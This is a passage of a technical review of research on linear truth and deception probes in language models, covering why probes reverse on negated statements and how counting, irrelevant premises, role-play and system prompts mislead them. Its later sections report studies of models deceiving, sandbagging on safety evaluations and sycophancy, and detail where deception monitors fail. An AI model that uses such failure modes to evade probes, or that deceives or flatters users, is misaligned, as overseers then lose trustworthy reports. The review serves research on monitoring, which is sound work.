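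The ranking is therefore reversed if P is longer than G and correct if G is longer. If the two are equally long, the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones, and the cluster is mixed. The same expression gives the angle between the two axes in Marks and Tegmark's plots. The expression is negative when the axes point in opposing directions, zero when they are perpendicular and positive when they begin to align. Their three stages would appear if P started out longer than G and G later became longer.

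By the same equation, if a fraction q of the training statements are negated, the probe points along G + (1 − 2q)P. If half are negated, P cancels out of both class averages and the probe points along G. Marks and Tegmark found that adding neg_cities to the training data improved generalisation, mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish translations. In Levinstein and Herrmann's easier test, 550 negations joined about 16,000 affirmative statements, so q was about 0.033 and 93% of P would remain. Their probes weren't linear and needn't have followed this formula, but the small share of negations may partly explain why adding them helped so little.

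### The reversal layer by layer

Poulis and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the final full stop, with the training average subtracted and no bias term, so the probe was purely a direction. They trained for 1,000 steps with weight decay, which limits the growth of the weights. The city data contained 1,594 plain statements, 1,116 for training and 478 for testing, and the same number of negated ones.

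In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements were already nearly perfect on plain statements at layer 4, but their AUROC on negated ones stayed near zero from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data ranked both kinds of statement well. Testing only on plain statements would have given no reason to choose layer 16 over layer 6.

To explain the change, they estimated Bürger and colleagues' two directions at each layer and measured how much of the truth-related variance each accounted for. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling.

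The table applies these shares to the worked example, with every probe scaled so that a true affirmative statement gets a logit of 6. If G and P are perpendicular, and we ignore noise and any shift between the two kinds of statement, each direction contributes to the logit in proportion to its variance.

| Share of P and G | Logit | Probability of "true" for a true negated statement |
|---|---|---|
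| 0.38 and 0.1 (layer 7) | 4.75tp + 1.25t | 0.03 |
| 2 to 1 (the worked example) | 4tp + 2t | 0.12 |
| Equal (layer 12) | 3tp + 3t | 0.50 |
| 1 to 2 (a hypothetical later layer) | 2tp + 4t | 0.88 |

On this rough calculation, the layer 7 probe would classify a true negated statement as false with 97% confidence, which counts as a confident error at a threshold of 0.95, unlike the 88% in the worked example. The actual confidences are unknown because Poulis and colleagues report AUROC rather than probabilities. They could be much higher or lower, because the word "not" also shifts the activations of all negated statements, both true and false.

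The early probes track association, which is truth multiplied by polarity. Poulis and colleagues loosely describe them as capturing "sentence polarity", but a probe that detected only polarity would give every affirmative statement the same score and couldn't have been nearly perfect on them.

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, and found that a direction learned from affirmative statements didn't separate negated ones. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional structure at that layer is a stage in the network's processing rather than a general property of how models encode truth. The equal shares at layer 12 support this argument, because they would lead one to expect the mixed cluster that Bürger and colleagues saw. A few layers earlier, the same method would have produced a reversed cluster.

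### Does it depend on the model?

Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed the failure to the probes, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute it to the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations. The four were the usual logistic regression and difference-of-means probes, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin) and a small neural network.

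| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, plain and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards. This is good evidence that a more flexible classifier wouldn't fix the problem, and it fits the argument above that no classifier can learn from affirmative statements alone which of two coinciding features to follow. Bao and colleagues also expect the probe that Bürger and colleagues designed to have little advantage in capable models, because the direction learned from affirmative statements is closer to the general one in those models. In their trial on yes/no questions, the probe behaved much like a difference-of-means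 probe.

However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so even 0.55 would pass. They also tested only one layer per model, the one that separated true and false statements most. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions level. Success on some topics but not others is about what one would expect there. Llama-2-7B might have passed at a later layer. The results in the table could arise because weaker models lack a consistent truth direction or because they form one at a later layer, and testing every layer would show which.

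Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a reason to doubt the stronger reading. He tested six open-weight base models, which had not been trained as assistants, and their post-trained versions. His probes decoded the truth of negated statements at or near the maximum in every model, including several base models that used this information poorly in their answers. He took activations at the end of a prompt asking about the statement, rather than at the statement's full stop, and he did not test the same models as Bao and colleagues. Still, his results suggest that a probe can fail on negations in a model where a different w would work.

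Some further evidence suggests that consistency improves with size and instruction tuning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) studied 16 models with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a linear probe without labels. CCS appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looks for a direction that gives the two versions complementary scores. The statements came in pairs, one harmful and one safe, and in one dataset the two differed only by a negation.

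They measured consistency with a contradiction index. It is high when the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. If the "Yes" versions score 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77, and if they score 0.92 and 0.14, it is 0.20. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, so the probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. By comparison, the index differed by 0.07 between pairs built by negation and a dataset that also included rephrased pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 52% of layers separated harmful from safe statements with an accuracy of at least 0.625, compared with 19% in smaller models.

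This study is only indirectly relevant to the reversal because it doesn't test whether a probe trained on affirmative sentences would reverse its predictions on negated ones. Its statements concern harm and stereotypes, not checkable facts, and CCS trains on both members of each pair.

### Exclusive-or

The truth of a city statement depends on two simpler features: whether the place names match and whether the sentence contains "not". The statement is false if it has either a mismatch or a "not" but not both, and true if it has both ("Paris is not in Japan") or neither ("Paris is in France"). This "exactly one" rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR.

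No linear probe can compute an XOR from two features that the network encodes only as separate directions. To prove it, let c be +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and let p be polarity as before. The four combinations are the corners of a square. Whatever w and b are, the logit of a linear probe then takes the form

z = αc + βp + γ

To get the true statements right, z must be positive at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1):

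α + β + γ > 0

−α − β + γ > 0

Adding these gives 2γ > 0. To get the false statements right, z must be negative at (−1, 1) and (1, −1):

−α + β + γ < 0

α − β + γ < 0

Adding these gives 2γ < 0. The two conclusions can't both hold, so no such probe exists. Geometrically, the two diagonals of the square cross at their midpoint, and that point can't be on both sides of a straight line.

If a network represented only the match and the polarity, therefore, no linear probe could separate true from false statements in a mix of affirmative and negated ones, although a probe could be perfect on either kind alone. Adding a third direction that carries the product cp lifts two opposite corners of the square out of the plane, so a flat boundary can pass between the pairs. The general truth direction G is such a direction, but it was still weak at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B.

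Networks seem to compute many XORs besides useful ones like this. In one example, half of the city statements, along with their negations, start with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in a sentence is of no obvious use in predicting text. Yet linear probes at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classify this XOR, and others like it, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. They still do so after the negated and the plain statements are each centred on their own average, which makes the word "not" undetectable to a linear probe.

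Nobody has a settled explanation. The network may compute many useful features that happen to correlate with combinations of the two, and a probe can add up their weak signals. Or the network may encode one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and even a small systematic difference would be enough to move the four corners out of a common plane. Chance seems less likely, because the result did not carry over to a copy of the network with shuffled weights. The effect also varies. In a preliminary test on another model, probes for a speaker's name and for the sentiment of a product review each exceeded 90%, but a probe for their XOR reached only 75%.

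Extra XORs turn features that never vary in the training data into confounders. If every training sentence begins with "Alice:", truth coincides with a combination of truth and speaker, just as t coincides with tp when every sentence is affirmative. A probe could learn both and fail on sentences that begin with "Bob:". In practice, truth probes trained on "Alice:" sentences work well on "Bob:" sentences, but probes trained on plain sentences transfer much less well to negated ones.

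The formula |G|² − |P|² suggests that a confounding XOR reverses the ranking only if the network encodes it more strongly than truth itself. XORs of unrelated features tend to be weak. In the Alice and Bob data, "not" appears along the direction of greatest variation and the speaker's name along the third greatest, but their XOR appears only from about the sixth onwards. The combination of truth and polarity is different because it is the match between city and country, not a by-product, and the network needs that match to determine whether the sentence is true.

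### Below chance because of the data split

A probe can also score below chance when the network doesn't encode anything backwards. The copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights should contain no usable information about truth, yet some truth probes on it scored below 50% on held-out statements. This is probably because of how a small, balanced dataset splits into training and test sets.

If ten statements mention India, five true and five false, a random 80/20 split might put five true and three false ones in the training set, leaving two false ones for the test set. A probe that learns "India means true" from this slight imbalance will get both test statements wrong. For every other country too, the label over-represented in the training set is under-represented in the test set. When cities and neg_cities are combined, each country has exactly as many true statements as false ones, because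 each statement and its negation name the same country and have opposite labels.

Whole sentences can have the same effect. In a random 80/20 split of the combined data, about 80% of the test statements have their opposite in the training set. A probe that responded to the pair "Paris, Japan" but was insensitive to "not" would give the test statement its opposite's label. The training data for Levinstein and Herrmann's easier test also included the affirmative version of every negated fact in the test, which may have lowered accuracy.

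Keeping each statement and its negation in the same set removes the problem, because each country then has equal numbers of true and false statements within both the training and test sets. Drawing the two sets independently, with replacement, also stops the contents of one from affecting the other, but some statements then appear in both.

The artefact can't explain the reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. It arises when a probe has little to learn except chance patterns in the sample, but Poulis and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on plain statements they had not been trained on. The statements were also the same at every layer, yet the ranking of the negated ones went from almost completely wrong at layer 10 to mostly right a few layers later.

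## Which other features of a statement or prompt mislead truth probes?

Adding "not" reverses the ranking of early-layer probes because closely associated words then tend to appear in false statements. The errors caused by other features are mostly less systematic. A probe that works on simple facts can do little better than chance when checking a statement requires counting, and an irrelevant sentence, an invented name or a long role-play can also mislead it. Several studies of these effects rely on AUROC, which doesn't show how many errors are confident or detect when all the scores in a cluster shift by the same amount.

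### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Their city statements ranged from single facts to pairs joined by "and" to counts. The simplest count lists two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder one lists five cities, and the hardest gives counts for two countries from a list of six cities. The researchers also wrote equations with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52". The false equations were off by at most 10.

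At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-city counts was almost perfect on new two-city counts but had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts. A probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82 on the five-city counts, so the activations contained linearly decodable information that the first probe missed.

The likely reason is that a two-city count can be checked without counting. The model seems to check each city separately, as with two facts joined by "and", since the signal for two-city counts appears in the same early layers as the signal for plain facts. The signal for five-city counts appears much later, as it does for arithmetic. The two probes may have learned to read the results of different computations. AUROC on newly trained probes dropped when the list grew from two cities to three but hardly dropped further at four or five, so counting explains the drop better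 than sentence length does.

A different w closes only part of the gap. The model may not compute five-city counts reliably, or it may store the result in a form that a linear probe on the last token can't detect. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer the questions, so their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Similarly, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic equations did worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation ones. Retraining on the longer equations doesn't always fix this. When the prompt asked the model to judge correctness, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on new three-operation equations.

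The probe trained on one-operation equations transferred much better to geography, averaging 0.96 on plain, negated and paired city facts. Equations don't mention cities or countries, so a learned association between the two can't explain this result. It is some of the best evidence that truth probes can find something general, even though the same probe fails on longer equations.

### Asking the model to judge

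In the negation experiments, each prompt contained only the statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the final token. For simple city facts, the new probes' directions were almost perpendicular to those of the original probes. Probes trained with different wordings of the request had closely aligned directions.

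Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation didn't cause the change. When the prompt included the question but not the closing "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. A nonsense opening ("Green table running bright.") followed by the statement and "Answer:" also changed the direction, though less than a request to judge did. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from reading the activation when the model is about to answer.

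The angle between two probes' weight vectors is a poor guide to how similarly they classify, so perpendicular directions don't necessarily mean a complete failure of transfer. For example, the weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 1/101, or about 0.01. But if the activations vary only in their first entry, the two probes' logits differ by a constant, so the probes rank all statements identically.

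Real activations do vary mostly along relatively few directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, put the effective number at under 100 for their data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They compare probes with a cosine that takes account of this, using the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

The correlation between the two probes' logits on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because the probe trained on the test domain was nearly perfect there, so any probe whose logits correlate strongly with its logits will also rank statements well. The measure can't predict failures on a new domain in advance, because computing it requires a probe already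 trained on that domain.

The transfer results of Poulis and colleagues vary more than the angles suggest. When they applied probes trained on bare statements to activations from prompts with the request, AUROC for plain and negated city facts fell sharply at some layers but not at others. AUROC was consistently much lower for counting, and for arithmetic it fell but did not collapse. Using the request in both training and testing sometimes helped. The one-operation arithmetic probe then reached 1.0 on simple city facts, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. In the two Gemma models, the improvement was greater for probes trained on counting.

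### Irrelevant premises

A probe ought to respond to some changes in context. If a passage states that four children are playing in water, the sentence "The children are wet" becomes more likely to be true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond only when they should. They placed a premise before each hypothesis, then replaced it with an unrelated premise or random characters. They ran these tests on Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using school science questions and descriptions of pictures the models couldn't see.

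Relevant premises shifted the probe's predictions in the right direction. On the science questions, the most accurate logistic regression probe for Llama-2-7B gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise, and 0.24 after a contradicting one, even though its training data contained no premises.

Irrelevant premises also moved the scores. On average, random characters moved the probability 1.04 times as far as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 0.90 times as far. Training on examples with premises lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, so irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of the real premise.

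The picture descriptions show a clearer mistake. In some prompts, the premise was followed by "is incorrect" instead of "is correct". If it is incorrect that children are playing in water, that gives no reason to think they are wet. Yet a probe trained without premises gave supported hypotheses an average probability of 0.71 with "is incorrect" and 0.67 with "is correct". The probe seems to have responded more to the content of the premise than to whether it was labeled correct.

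Unlike most of these studies, Schouten and colleagues report probabilities, but they don't count confident errors. They also rescaled the probes to equalize the variance of their predictions without premises, so the reported probabilities aren't the raw ones. The ratios ignore the direction in which scores move, so they don't show whether irrelevant text shifts all the scores one way or moves them in different directions.

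### Typos, word order and translation

In all these cases, the probe's direction could be largely at fault, since training on the new kind of input usually helped. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the information about truth itself survives a change in wording. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, "Yoda" word order ("Much to learn, you still have") or machine translation into French and Spanish, then both trained and tested new probes on the altered statements. A low AUROC here means that truth has become harder to decode, not just that an old probe transfers badly.

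Perplexity measures how unusual each altered dataset is to the model, and it is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. On simple statements, linear and nonlinear probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, both declined at nearly the same rate, so a more flexible classifier didn't prevent the loss. Translation lowered AUROC more than perplexity would predict, since the French and Spanish text had no higher perplexity than the English.

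Negation barely changed the nonlinear probe's AUROC. This agrees with the evidence that probes fail on negated statements because of what they learn from affirmative ones, not because information about negated ones is missing.

The decline appeared in all four model families. It was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, and almost absent in Gemma-3-4B. It was about as steep when the exam questions were limited to those that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain it.

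Some of the loss may be unavoidable. A typo can make a name unrecognisable even to a person, and machine translation introduces errors. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that punctuation noise is unlike ordinary use. The changes in writing style that misled the medical probes are more realistic, but that study tested the probes on new styles without retraining them, so it doesn't show how much of the loss retraining would have recovered. Haller and colleagues measured only AUROC.

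### Statements about things that don't exist

A two-way probe has to place every statement on a scale from false to true, including statements that fit neither label. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) created such statements by generating names in which letters tend to follow one another as they do in real names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They did the same for medicines and diseases and for dictionary words, and tested 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters.

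Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let a difference-of-means probe abstain. For each statement in a calibration set with known labels, the method computes exp(−ys), where s is the probe's score and y is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The result is small when the score fits the label. The method then finds a cutoff such that 90% of the calibration statements have values at or below it. For a new statement, it computes the value under both labels and accepts a label only if its value is at or below the cutoff and the other label's value is above it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted all other statements as "neither".

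The probe rarely recognised statements that were neither true nor false. On word definitions in the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, it recognised only 7% of these statements and labelled the rest true or false. Because the cutoff was fixed in advance, this result is the closest any of these studies comes to a count of confident errors.

The formula shows why the method has trouble with unfamiliar statements. If the cutoff is 0.5, the label "true" meets it when s is at least 0.69, and "false" meets it when s is at most −0.69. The method gives neither label only when s falls between these values, and an unfamiliar statement can score far outside that range. The 90% guarantee also applies only to statements from the same source as the calibration set, which contained no invented names.

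Their alternative adds a third class, "neither", and combines three linear probes that each separate one class from the other two. Each probe learns which tokens carry its signal instead of always reading the last one. It first fits a boundary using all the tokens, then keeps the high-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence that completes the claim, and finally fits an ordinary linear classifier to those. A formula turns the three scores into probabilities, and conformal prediction lets the combined probe abstain when no single label stands out.

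In the same Qwen model, the three-class probe identified almost all the "neither" statements. It also transferred fairly well between topics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on word definitions averaged 0.90 on city statements and 0.72 on medical ones. Probes trained on city statements scored 0.63 on definitions and 0.62 on medical statements.

The comparison favours the three-class probe, which was trained on invented names. The probe may also have learned to recognise unfamiliar names rather than statements without a truth value. The "neither" signal often appears in early layers, and sometimes at the word "Staakess", before the sentence makes a claim. In Llama-3-8B, statements about moniliasis, a real infection, fell close to the "neither" region. That would be useful if the model has little information about moniliasis, but it means the third class depends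 on familiarity.

The label "neither true nor false" is also debatable for these statements. If no city is called Staakess, one could reasonably call the claim about its location false. Some of a two-way probe's errors on these statements therefore count as errors only under the labels that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the labels by retraining probes after relabelling invented, fictional or meaningless statements as true.

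### Different kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They wrote or adapted statements that were true by definition, true of the world, logically valid, true within a work of fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or ethically acceptable. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of the five kinds transferred well to the other four, so probes can evidently handle quite large changes of subject.

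The probes transferred badly to two datasets about lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One dataset concerned sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer for the user's, and as honest if it kept its first answer. These labels can differ from whether the response is true, because a model that switches from a wrong answer to the user's correct one is counted as lying.

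In the other dataset, true and false statements came after a prompt that asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expected false statements, so Ying and colleagues labeled the true ones as lies. Under these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have had an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have had an AUROC near 1. A result around 0.55 suggests that the probes did neither consistently. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, partly because the labels had trained it to give literally true statements low scores.

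A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so a single w could separate the classes in every dataset. The poor transfer from one dataset to another therefore doesn't show that the information is missing or nonlinear.

The joint direction could still be a sum of narrower ones. Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked across all or several domains and still found directions that worked well in one domain but near chance in the others. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along most of these narrower directions slightly widened the gap in probability between right and wrong answers, while pushing them along the general direction narrowed it. The experiment used only factual questions, which may have favoured the narrower directions. A good joint probe is strong evidence that truth is linearly decodable across these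 datasets, but weaker evidence that the model uses one general truth direction.

Training a model further as an assistant seems to make its sycophancy harder for truth probes to detect. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues, like Poulis and colleagues, don't report the probes' confidence.

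### Long conversations

A probe can also score the same question differently at different points in one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes/no questions. They read the activation at the answer, so they could score both "Yes" and "No" for each question, regardless of which answer the model would have chosen.

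Their first probe's predictions reversed when the user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a couple of deliberately wrong answers. They therefore trained a more robust probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. Then they replayed two conversations to the model, one in which it discussed whether it was conscious and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

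The sturdier probe still ranked the answers to general science questions correctly after both conversations, but it reversed its ranking on questions about the topic under discussion. Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the logit of each wrong answer from the logit of the right one and added up the differences. The total for the topic questions went from positive to negative. The effect appeared in all the layers where the probe initially worked reliably. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the total changed little in the 4-billion-parameter model.

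The role the model is playing seems to matter most. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect than the conversations. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras moved the scores much of the way back, though the ranking remained reversed. The model itself answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, so the probe may have followed the answer that suited the role.

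The consciousness questions are less convincing as a test of truth because the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and they reversed too.

Differences between logits are closer to measuring confidence than AUROC is, but they don't show how far either answer is from the boundary. A right answer at −1 and a wrong one at 1 give the same difference as a right answer at 4 and a wrong one at 6. The probe mislabels both answers in the first case, but only the wrong one in the second, because it labels both as right. In the consciousness conversation, the ranking reversed and all the answers moved towards "wrong", both to some degree.

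### Types of cluster

The table gives the type of cluster that best fits each result. Where a study reports only averages or AUROC, the type is inferred from those figures.

| Structure | Type of cluster | Evidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting over longer lists | Mixed | 0.57 on five-city lists after training on two-city lists; 0.82 after training on five-city lists (Poulis and colleagues) | AUROC |
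| More arithmetic operations | Mixed | Below 0.65 on three operations after training on two (Poulis and colleagues) | AUROC |
| Request to judge correctness | Unclear; depends on layer and task | Nearly perpendicular directions, with sharp drops at some layers (Poulis and colleagues) | AUROC and cosine |
| Irrelevant premises | Unclear; shifted or mixed | Random characters moved scores 1.04 times as far as real premises (Schouten and colleagues) | Average probabilities |
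| Typos, word order, translation | Partly mixed | AUROC fell even after retraining on the altered text (Haller and colleagues) | AUROC |
| Invented names | None of the three, as neither label applies | A two-way probe recognised 7% in one model (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | Labels at a 90% coverage setting |
| Sycophantic answers | Mixed | About 0.55; high after joint training (Ying and colleagues) | AUROC |
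| Prompt to play a dishonest person | Mixed; partly reversed in the other direction | About 0.55, and 0.28 from this dataset to ordinary statements (Ying and colleagues) | AUROC |
| Long role-play conversations | Reversed, sometimes also shifted | Topic questions reversed while general ones kept their order (Lampinen and colleagues) | Differences between logits |

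## What do lie and deception probes mistake for lying?

Ying and colleagues' truth probes did little better than chance on two datasets about lying. Other researchers train probes on lying itself, which is harder to set up because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and nobody can directly check what a language model believes. Researchers usually get a model to lie by giving it an instruction, a role or an incentive. Each method leaves its own traces in the activations, and a probe can learn to detect those traces instead of the lie.

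### Apollo Research's probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result, and it is strong. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on more realistic kinds of deception, such as deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the dataset. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger the probe, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

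For the training data, the researchers placed the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and labelled the activations by the instruction. Since the facts were identical, the probe can only have learned something about the effect of the instruction. It is impressive that this carried over to deception in other settings, but exactly what the probe learned remains unclear.

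Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the project, describes several kinds of false alarm. The probe fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. It also fired far more on honest replies in the test scenarios than on chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text *about* deception. Honest replies on that subject are a shifted cluster, as described earlier. A threshold set to give a 1% false alarm rate on unrelated chat guarantees that rate only for unrelated chat.

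Some errors came from averaging the probe's scores across every token in a reply. The mean can be wrong even when the individual scores look reasonable. If five tokens of a lie score 4 and the 95 harmless tokens around them score −1, the mean is −0.75. Other errors had no easy explanation, including a high score on a plainly honest reply.

The headline catch rate also needs correcting. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies, and the AUROCs didn't change. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* recalculated nine of Apollo's published values from the released scores and matched them exactly.

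The same post applied the method to five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on one deception dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from that dataset and 0.468 on two other datasets. An average that close to 0.5 could come from mixed clusters or from good and reversed rankings cancelling out.

### Falsehoods told in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough search for what these probes detect. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, for a total of 8,916 answers. The first time, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) told the model to be a helpful assistant. The second time, it assigned the model one of 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts. The roles came from the real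 world (such as a flat-earther), fiction (such as a citizen of Star Trek's Federation) and history (such as a medieval physician).

For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, Llama said the landing was real when answering as an assistant, but said the government had faked it when playing a conspiracy theorist. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character, and the first author checked them by hand. They count the in-character answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default.

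In these data, a probe could predict the label from the system prompt alone, because every false answer follows a role prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the role prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist prompt comes before both "the landing was real" and "the government faked it".

Comparing a probe's AUROC on the two versions helps to identify what it detects. A probe that detected only the system prompt would score 1 on the first version and 0.5 on the second. A probe that detected only whether an answer suits the current role would score 0.5 on the first version, where every answer suits its role, and 0 on the second. Only a probe that tracked the model's default answer would score 1 on both.

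An answer that suits the role is also the more probable continuation and the one that complies with the prompt, so a probe could be responding to any of these three properties. To separate them, von Klinski and colleagues wrote three more test sets. In each set, the true answer lacks one of the properties.

In the **likelihood** set, the model plays a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After many rounds of wrong answers, the model is more likely to answer "No" than "Yes" to "Is 11 a prime number?" The researchers checked that the false answer was more likely in every example.

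In the **persona belief** set, the model plays someone with a private false belief. One character, Nora, thinks 7 times 6 is 13. The prompt explicitly allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither answer breaks an instruction.

In the **compliance** set, the true answer breaks a formatting rule. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

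They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Role's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
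| True facts after an honest or "dishonest" instruction (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| An earlier version with "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
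| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Apollo's main probe drops from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers follow the role's prompt, roughly what one would expect from a probe that mostly detects the system prompt. This fits its training data, in which only the instruction differed between the two classes. The "Did you lie?" probe does worse and ranks most pairs backwards. Pasting in an answer the model wouldn't have given doesn't explain these drops, since the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when both answers followed the *assistant* prompt.

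The clearest reversals are on the compliance set, where eight of the nine rows are below 0.5 and six are below 0.15. The exception is the "Are you being deceptive?" probe. Apollo's researchers gave it the opposite sign from the one its wording suggests because that worked better on their data, but on these data the probe mostly works backwards. With its sign flipped, it would score 0.804 on separate prompts and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

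von Klinski and colleagues attribute these failures to concepts that correlate with truth in the training data. That is the confounder mechanism described earlier, and it fits most of the probes. It fits the first row less well. Those training statements came without a chat format or any instructions, so no example complied with an instruction or broke one. Yet the probe's AUROC on the compliance set is 0.070. A likelier explanation is that the network represents breaking an instruction partly along the same direction as saying something false. A probe could then pick up the confounder from the way the network arranges its activations, even if the training data never varied it.

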